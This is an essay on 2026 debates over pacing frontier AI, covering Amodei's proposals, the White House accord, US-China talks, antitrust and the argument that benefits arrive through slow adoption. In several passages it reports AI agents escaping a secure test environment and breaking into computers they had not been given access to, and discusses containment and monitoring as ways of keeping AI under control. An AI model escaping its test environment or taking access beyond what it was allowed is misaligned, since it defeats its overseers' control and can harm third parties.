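Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed on the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply, in which he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Senior staff at several of the companies had already signed a statement in July about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

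The companies said they wanted to slow down, but this is weaker evidence that they could cooperate than it looks. Even players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer joint restraint to a race. The endorsements don't show that any company would have kept to a deal once it could gain by breaking it.

### Trump and Sacks reply

President Trump answered the next day. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and said he didn't want to give up the American edge over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On 14 September he wrote on his social network that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he added. "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so."

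Aschenbrenner wanted to spend part of the American lead on safety, but Trump took it as a reason not to spend any.

Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, reports David Sacks's view that Altman and Amodei could control AI's pace without a regulatory framework. This is a fair challenge to the companies' sincerity about wanting to slow down, and a company can act alone, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra that month. But Sacks's argument doesn't answer the July statement, which was about the pressure on any company that slows alone.

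Trump also wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. But on the same day, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry criticised the calls to slow down, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Beijing evidently didn't see an American slowdown as an advantage for China, and it didn't offer to join one.

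### The antitrust problem

Sacks's advice also carried a legal risk if the companies followed it together. On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by its own choice. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

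There is little evidence of a deal, since the executives endorsed an essay but did not agree on a speed or a date. The legal worry is still reasonable. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that competing on price would endanger the public.

Amodei had expected this, and had asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Senators sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their market position (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission,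 doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules and an antitrust shield at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics of the industry, who usually disagree with the administration, agreed with it on this. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already gives them several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal one, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department, for instance,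 can issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether it would challenge their plan. One expert pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors. Another warned that regulators lack both the authority and the expertise to trade competition against safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and gave no count of the answers, so this is only a sample of expert opinion.

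Joint testing standards are therefore probably safe under antitrust law. An agreed limit on speed, which a slowdown needs most, is risky. But antitrust law stops only private agreements, so the companies could all follow a limit set by Congress. The main obstacle was that the federal government didn't want to set one.

### The White House accord

What Washington offered instead came on 29 September, when Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord's name doesn't mean that it covers only systems far beyond human ability. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'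 Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should establish for their frontier models:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that the model doesn't break into other systems.
2. **An internal check.** A team inside the company tests whether those controls work and whether colleagues fix the problems they find.
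3. **An outside auditor.** An independent evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The third layer resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, though an auditor can assess a company's controls without anything like an employee's access. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

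Signing was voluntary, and the accord created no new legal duties. It says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A signatory that ignores the accord may suffer for breaking a public promise, but the accord itself provides no penalty.

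Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Congress has not turned any of the four layers into law.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments also talked to each other that autumn. The firmest result came from a Chinese state visit that Trump hosted in September. The White House fact sheet on the visit describes steps that Amodei later applauded, including a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported that the United States had also announced a dialogue with China on AI.

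The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident shows why a hotline would be useful. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick call could prevent retaliation, though having a hotline wouldn't slow the race.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, and the public record of that meeting is mostly what each side said afterwards. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of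 military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

A promise about military decisions would matter a great deal because it bears directly on the danger of a "flash war" between automated systems. But only one side's treasury secretary has stated it, and only in speech, so neither country can hold the other to it. Even the written results set no limits on training or deployment and provide no means of inspection. They do show that the two governments can discuss AI safety while they compete, which the strictest version of the race argument rules out. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* saw that distrust as the most urgent problem to fix.

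### The November proposals

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines federal legislation based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, test every frontier model.
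3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires what Anthropic now does voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
5. **Pacing.** Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain thresholds of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

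He also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm. Unlike most existing American rules, the waiting period would slow research as well as release.

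Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, which would reduce these delays to about two and four weeks respectively, if it continued throughout the period of fastest progress. A six-week delay to one round of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, but they show that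 voluntary measures like these would have little effect.

### How much slowing needs China

The United States leads China by roughly eight months. If only the United States adopted the waiting period and China kept up its present pace, the lead would shrink, by Lifland's figures, to between three and four and a half months by the time AI could do most office work. That is a real loss, but the United States would still be ahead. So modest restraint is not futile, even if other countries don't join.

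Amodei says that slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two would help, but that is longer than the whole American lead. The September essay says a coordinated strategy could gain this time without giving up the lead, which can be true only if China also slows down, either by agreement or because it has too few chips.

Amodei relies heavily on chip export controls. He still holds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and his international step includes both coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". His company, Anthropic, has long taken this position. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. In a paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies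 must lead in both developing and deploying AI. According to Mowshowitz, the November essay supports three bills on chips. Its response to the worry about China is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

This position is coherent, because limiting China's chips gives America more time to be careful and a way to respond if China breaks an agreement. But the controls also make an agreement harder to reach, since Amodei is asking Beijing to slow down alongside a country that openly intends to keep it behind. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* made a similar complaint about an earlier essay, in which cooperation mainly meant an alliance of democracies that excluded autocracies. The controls have also already pushed China to build its own chip industry, so they may gain America less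 time in future.

Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so an American slowdown alone can't be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an international deal. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China by other means. This plan includes a response to defection, but the United States would give up some of its lead before knowing whether China will reciprocate.

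Either plan needs verification between governments that don't trust each other. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues for borrowing from decades of arms control, which produced inspection systems that worked between enemies. It also recommends that the United Nations begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, rather than Amodei's thresholds for capability and safety. Such limits are probably easier to check across borders, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, while rivals could keep disagreeing about whether a model is safe enough. Inspectors would still have to tell research from work for customers, which may run on the same machines.

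### Did the race argument defeat the slowdown?

The leading American competitors said they wanted to slow down, the president answered that whoever wins AI wins, and the agreement that followed set no limit on speed. This appears to be the best example so far of concern about losing the race preventing restraint. It is also awkward for advocates of racing, because the competitors themselves asked to slow down.

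The race argument probably helped keep the White House from setting a limit. But officials who rejected the antitrust exemption accused the companies of protecting their market, an objection that doesn't depend on competition with China. The companies also never publicly agreed on a limit for the government to reject. The September essay didn't specify how much they should slow down, and Amodei's figure of 60 to 90 days came two months after the accord. It is unknown whether the companies would have accepted a limit that hurt them.

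On a kinder reading, the race argument left room for safeguards. Fifteen days after his post, Trump endorsed outside audits and board oversight, and his government set up an incident hotline with the rival he wanted to beat. These are real additions, but they are also the safeguards that cause the least delay, and the companies can drop the audits at any time.

### Whose interests pacing serves

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, distrusts the proposal because of who is making it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says but argues that Amodei's suggestions all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the commercial race when he made them. A general slowdown would help it stay ahead. Karpf's strongest evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's sale of shares to the public, which went ahead in November.

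Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would work. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks obey because the government can fine them. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its fraud came to light.

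The November essay answers part of this criticism. It proposes a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own models, leave states free to go further and keep the company open to lawsuits, which would be an odd request from a company seeking a monopoly. However, proposing the law carries little risk while Congress seems unlikely to pass it, and a legal mandate wouldn't fix the problem of pay if the evaluators still came from small private organisations. Karpf wants public officials to write and enforce the rules. That would also solve the antitrust problem and bind a company whether or not its chief executive was sincere.

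The companies' self-interest is a reason to look at what they give up, though it doesn't make the case for pacing wrong. Anthropic has so far accepted a 14-day wait and a six-week delay to one training run. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. Altman said OpenAI would put off its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

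## The argument that benefits come through slow adoption

Amodei, Trump and Lifland disagree about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up, but they all think the lead matters. Some economists and political scientists think a lead of a few months makes very little difference. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Most of the economy can use such a technology, it keeps improving for a long time, and its full benefits come only after its users have invented many other things to go with it. On this view, building the best model first is only an early step, because countries benefit from AI over decades, as firms and households learn to use it.

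### From a method to a changed workplace

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for a World Bank conference, separates four stages between a discovery and its full effect. Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton, and he takes his AI examples from programming. Electricity went through similar stages:

| Stage | AI | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Large language models | The dynamo and the electric motor |
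| Product | A code editor with AI built in | Motors and power that a factory can buy |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | A factory swaps its steam engine for a motor |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Factories designed around electric power |

A company can offer a new AI product to a billion people in a day. People need longer to use it well, because they have to change their habits and learn where the product fails. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use amounted to at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

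Adaptation is even slower. A law firm that wants more from AI than quicker first drafts has to change who writes, who checks, what it charges and whom it hires. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so a model can't read it, and each firm has to experiment for itself. A better model may need less supervision, so the firm may have to change less, but the model can't make these decisions for the firm. Adoption and adaptation therefore take up most of the time between discovery and benefit for a technology that thousands of different industries use.

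### Electricity in the factory

By 1990, companies had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity (the amount an economy produces from its workers and equipment) was growing slowly. That year, the economist Paul David's article "The Dynamo and the Computer" explained this by comparing computers to electricity, which had once looked just as disappointing.

Thomas Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, and his companies opened generating stations in London and New York in 1882. By the turn of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of factory power in the United States, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light, as *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts. Electric motors' share of factory power passed one half around 1920 and reached roughly 80 percent by 1929.

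In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Builders stacked workshops on several floors to keep the shafts short. Managers had to place machines where the shafts could reach them, even if that didn't suit the order of the work, and a breakdown could stop a whole floor. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

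The larger gains came when manufacturers put a separate motor on each machine. Without shafts, they could put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop or move one without stopping the rest. They also had to hire and train people differently, because workers in the new plants had more autonomy. But a manufacturer with a sound steam-powered building had little reason to pull it down, especially while electricity was expensive, so the gains came only as new plants were built.

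American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, some 40 years after Edison's stations opened. David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives more weight to other developments of that decade, including new management methods and economic conditions.

The London power station started up in January 1882, nearly eight months before the one in New York, yet by the 1920s American factories had gone further in adopting electric drive than British ones. The same American inventor was behind both stations, so this wasn't a contest between nations. Still, it is hard to find anything Britain gained from starting earlier.

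Computers and motors are very different, and some economists doubted the comparison. David responded in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* with further evidence that the two technologies had spread in similar ways. AI may fit the pattern less well, because it reaches users over existing networks and a company can rewrite its software much faster than it can rebuild a factory. AI can also help a company redesign its operations, which the electric motor couldn't do.

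### Why early gains may not show up

Time spent on reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology spends heavily on new procedures, training, custom software and other things that national accounts mostly miss. Statisticians count the workers who do this but not what they produce, so productivity seems to fall. Later the firm earns a return on these unmeasured assets, and productivity seems to rise faster than it really does. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

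A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the work and output falls to 90 units a year, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. Then the ten return to production, and the firm makes 104 units a year. Measured productivity rises almost 16 percent from its low point, but much of that rise comes from the ten workers going back to their old jobs. Even the four extra units are partly a return on the two years of redesign, which were never recorded as investment.

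For a whole economy, the relationship is approximately

measured growth ≈ true growth − *aI* + *bK*,

where *I* is the growth of unrecorded investment, *K* is the growth of the stock of assets it has built up, and *a* and *b* are their weights in the economy. Early on, investment grows quickly while the stock is still too small to matter, so measured growth is too low. Once investment levels off, the stock goes on producing income, and measured growth is too high.

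Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that US productivity was 11.3 percent higher than official figures at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017, mainly because of software. The version published in 2021 kept the 15.9 percent figure. The effect of AI was then "small but growing".

A weak productivity figure is therefore poor evidence either that a technology has failed or that large gains are on the way, because technologies that eventually raise productivity look the same during the dip as those that never do. The J-curve is more useful for showing what work adoption requires. A country that gets a better model a few months earlier still has to retrain its workers and redesign their jobs.

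### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI. They call AI a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They mean that people and institutions will keep control of AI and that its economic effects will take decades. They say this holds however fast AI methods improve, because a better method still has to become a product and then spread.

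They expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, based on predictions of, for example, crime or the mistreatment of children. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting infections that had already been found.

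Safety also slows learning. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because each round took place on real roads.

Some of this slowness comes from regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's rules for high-risk AI. A government that abolished such rules to win a race would remove one reason to expect slow adoption, so the prediction of slow adoption is not an argument that the rules are unnecessary.

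### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. Modern humans have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Similarly, a model may be able to give exact instructions for moving money between bank accounts but have no access to an account.

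The feared loss of control over AI has two steps. A system gains power as it becomes more capable, then uses that power against human wishes. Alignment researchers mostly try to prevent the second step by giving a powerful system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first, using methods engineers already know. They would give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible where possible, and install circuit breakers that stop it at a set limit. They expect that people will trust a system with important tasks only after it has done well on minor ones.

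This argument holds as long as people decide what an AI system may access. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is a problem for it, because the agents broke into computers they had not been given access to, and did so before any customer adoption. Better containment, which Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend, might have prevented this, but the incident shows that a capable system can sometimes obtain power without an institution granting it.

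### Why they expect no race in deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor see competitors cutting corners on safety as an old problem with a known remedy, regulation. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners all did it while other people suffered the harm, and stopped when regulation held them responsible. Among self-driving car companies, carelessness was often bad for business even before there was much regulation. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The outcome was worse in social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

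Narayanan and Kapoor saw little reason for countries to race to deploy AI carelessly, because most accidents harm the country that allowed them. Countries had an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power, where accidents at home turned the public against the industry. They accepted that a government might still sacrifice safety at home so that its companies could win abroad. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, because American talk of a race was about building models, and nobody was rushing to use them carelessly.

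Hegseth's January 2026 order to speed commercial models into military use has made this argument harder to make. The order doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, but it shows how much that exclusion matters.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that build resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and keep working. Their proposals include securing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, and training more experts for government. Most of these measures would help however AI turns out. They also favour open models and competition, though they admit these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

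"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, bans on open-weight models or export limits. Enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, because the knowledge needed to build good models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling. Concentrating AI in few hands, as a Manhattan Project for AGI would, also creates single points of failure. Computer worms spread quickly in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant model could affect every product built on it.

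In their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan take a slightly softer line. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They describe chip export controls, which the first essay counted as nonproliferation, as a "modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree. They also say that testing models before release could give defenders more time if done well.

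They argue that resilience is neglected because the American government struggles with ordinary policymaking. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. Their programme is therefore harder to carry out than the policies it is meant to replace, and they offer no quick way to make Congress more effective.

Their argument also allows more regulation than the word "normal" suggests. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

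### Nations that spread a technology widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this case for nations in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) summary of the book for the International Monetary Fund, a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology across many sectors than from dominating the newest ones. Ding argues against the theory that a country rises by entering a few leading industries first and profiting before others catch up. He supports his view with three cases, which the Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* describes as studies of how nations adapted their institutions to new technology.

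In explaining Britain's rise in the First Industrial Revolution, Ding stresses the spread of iron machinery through many trades rather than the cotton mills that usually come to mind. French science was at least as good, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines.

Before 1914 Germany led the world in chemicals, but it was the United States that overtook Britain in productivity. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to use these technologies. He thinks electricity spread too late to explain a change that had happened by 1914, which agrees with David's dates.

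Japan did not overtake the United States, though by the 1980s its companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics and many Americans expected it to. American firms of all kinds took up computers faster, helped by universities that trained many more software engineers.

In each case the winner had a broad supply of competent engineers, while its rival often had brilliant inventors or a dominant industry. The pattern is persuasive, but three cases can't rule out other explanations, such as the size of the American market or the collapse of Japanese property and share prices after 1990. Knowing the winner also makes it easier to identify the technology that mattered. Ding therefore also tests statistically whether countries with a larger base of software skills adopt computers faster.

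### Ding's comparison of the United States and China

Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, applied the theory to China in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee. He sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into those that measure innovation, such as spending on research by top firms, and those that measure diffusion, such as links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rank in each group, so a lower number is better. He set other measures beside these:

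| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank for innovation, 2020 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Average rank for diffusion, 2020 | 26.9 | 47.2 |
| Rank for access to and use of digital technology, 2017 | 16 | 83 |
| Firms' adoption of cloud computing, 2018 | over 85% | less than half the US rate |
| Universities that meet a basic standard in AI, 2020–21 | 159 | 29 |

A university met the standard in the last row if it had at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. This low standard suits Ding's purpose, because he wants to count the universities that can train competent engineers, not identify where the best scientists work.

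Ding's essay *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) calls this pattern of strong invention and weak adoption a "diffusion deficit." Ding sees a precedent in the Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements led outsiders to overestimate its technological strength. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that political leaders fixate on the wrong things in the AI race.

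The figures are rough because averaging ranks hides how far apart countries are, and the result depends on which indicators Ding put in each group. Most of the data also predate ChatGPT, and the digital technology ranking is the oldest. China may have improved a good deal since then, a possibility Ding was asked about in Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion*. China's AI Plus plan is aimed at this weakness in diffusion.

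Ding told the senators that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water". Part of his reasoning was that Chinese language models trailed by years rather than months, as he had recently written, but the gap is now about eight months. His argument from diffusion doesn't depend on that gap. He wanted more money for community colleges and for centres that help small businesses adopt AI, which have little in common with a crash programme to build AGI.

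### No single date of arrival

According to the argument from slow adoption, no single date of arrival decides who benefits from AGI. This contradicts one premise of the case for racing, that the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage. If one country builds AGI eight months before another but needs 20 years to reorganise its economy around it, and the second country needs only 15, the second gets the full benefit four years and four months sooner. Ideas also cross borders. Ding cites an estimate that rich countries owe 93 percent of their productivity growth to knowledge that originated abroad.

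The other two premises, that China is racing and that brakes cause delay, may still be true. But the delay matters less if it postpones the start of a process that takes decades.

The argument also does not cover every kind of advantage. Ding told the Senate that his testimony had less bearing on military power, where being first may deserve more weight, although an armed force can also invent a weapon and then fail to spread it through its units. AI laboratories can adopt AI unusually fast, because they can use a new model to help develop the next one without retraining hospital staff or rebuilding a factory. If that produced a sudden leap in capability, the rest of the economy might be a poor guide to what followed. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a related objection. It accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies, and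 concludes that the West must keep control of AI's direction.

Someone could also accept Ding's theory and call for a race to adopt AI instead. A few weeks of testing before a model's release would hardly affect a 20-year adoption process, but a confusing rule that discouraged every hospital or bank from using AI might slow it for years. Clear rules can also speed adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid, and to the 2016 federal drone rules, which were followed by rapid growth in registered drones and certified pilots.

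### Do harms wait for adoption?

Critics of the race often go from "there is no finish line" to "there is time for safeguards". The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The benefits of AI arrive over decades, as people adopt it.
2. So releasing a model a few months later barely changes which country benefits most.
3. So a country can afford to wait until its safeguards are ready.

Delay still reduces the total benefit from AI, even when adoption is slow. If AI would raise a country's output by 20 percent, in equal steps over 20 years, starting the whole process a month late would lose the country about 1.7 percent of one year's output in total. The loss would be the same if the full gain had been due all at once. The real loss from a delayed release is probably smaller, because firms can keep retraining staff and redesigning work with the previous model. But slow adoption mainly protects a country's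 position relative to its rivals, and doesn't make the benefits worth less.

The claim that a country has time to prepare safeguards at leisure also assumes that harms, like benefits, arrive slowly and only as people adopt AI. This is reasonable for many accidents. A faulty medical model can't injure patients in hospitals that don't use it, and a hospital that tries it on one ward may discover the fault before using the model more widely.

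The assumption fails for deliberate misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their follow-up, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. A criminal with a model that finds software flaws needs no new building, union agreement or regulator's approval. For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan argue instead that defenders can use the same tools and often know their own systems better. Automated tools have been better than unaided humans at finding flaws for years, and they came to be used mainly for defence. The assumption also fails for a system that escapes during testing, since it can do damage before it has any users.

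If harms can come quickly while benefits come slowly, the case for delaying a risky release is stronger, because a country loses little of its position by waiting and may avoid much damage. Kapoor and Narayanan resist that conclusion, arguing that open models follow the best closed ones within months, so holding a model back gains only those months. They want governments to use that time to strengthen defences. But the places they worry about most, such as schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, are slow to adopt new technology, including the tools they would need to defend themselves.

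## Does the slow-adoption argument hold in 2026?

The slow-adoption argument makes three predictions that recent data can test. The first is that people will take up AI products quickly but change how they work slowly, so models will be able to do far more than the economy gets out of them. The second is that jobs will shift over years. The third is that AI laboratories will not suddenly leap so far ahead that the pace of adoption elsewhere stops mattering. The first two predictions have done fairly well, but the third is in more doubt than it was in April 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology".

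### Many users, few hours

More than a billion people now use AI. To compare its spread with that of earlier technologies, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed working-age Americans with questions like those once used in official surveys about computers. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, which they wrote with colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that 55 percent used generative AI in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. At a similar stage, 20 percent used personal computers and 30 percent used the internet.

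Most of this use was shallow. Generative AI took up 5.7 percent of working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent nine months earlier. If the share kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would pass one half in about five years. Electric motors took about 20 years to make a similar rise in American factories. Adoption usually slows as a technology spreads, and more hours of use don't mean that workplaces have been redesigned, but AI seems to be spreading faster than electricity did.

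Firms were further behind, with 9.7 percent using AI to produce goods or services in early August 2025, up from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023, according to the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses. The St. Louis researchers estimated that generative AI might have raised productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release, but they based this on how much time users said they saved. Nobody has isolated such an effect in the official statistics, and the J-curve is a reason not to expect it to show up there yet. All these figures are more than a year old, and the models of 2026 can do much more, so people probably use AI more heavily now.

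Narayanan also uses ChatGPT to show how far use lags behind capability. In remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, he noted that on any given day, fewer than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of paying users had been using its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. But Sam Altman had released those numbers in August 2025 to show how quickly they were changing. Within days of the launch of GPT-5, which could start reasoning without users having to select it, the shares had risen to 7 and 24 percent. Some slow adoption is due to poor product design, which a company can fix quickly.

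### Finished projects and young workers

Capability has grown much faster than use. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, about twice that of the company's Opus 5.5.

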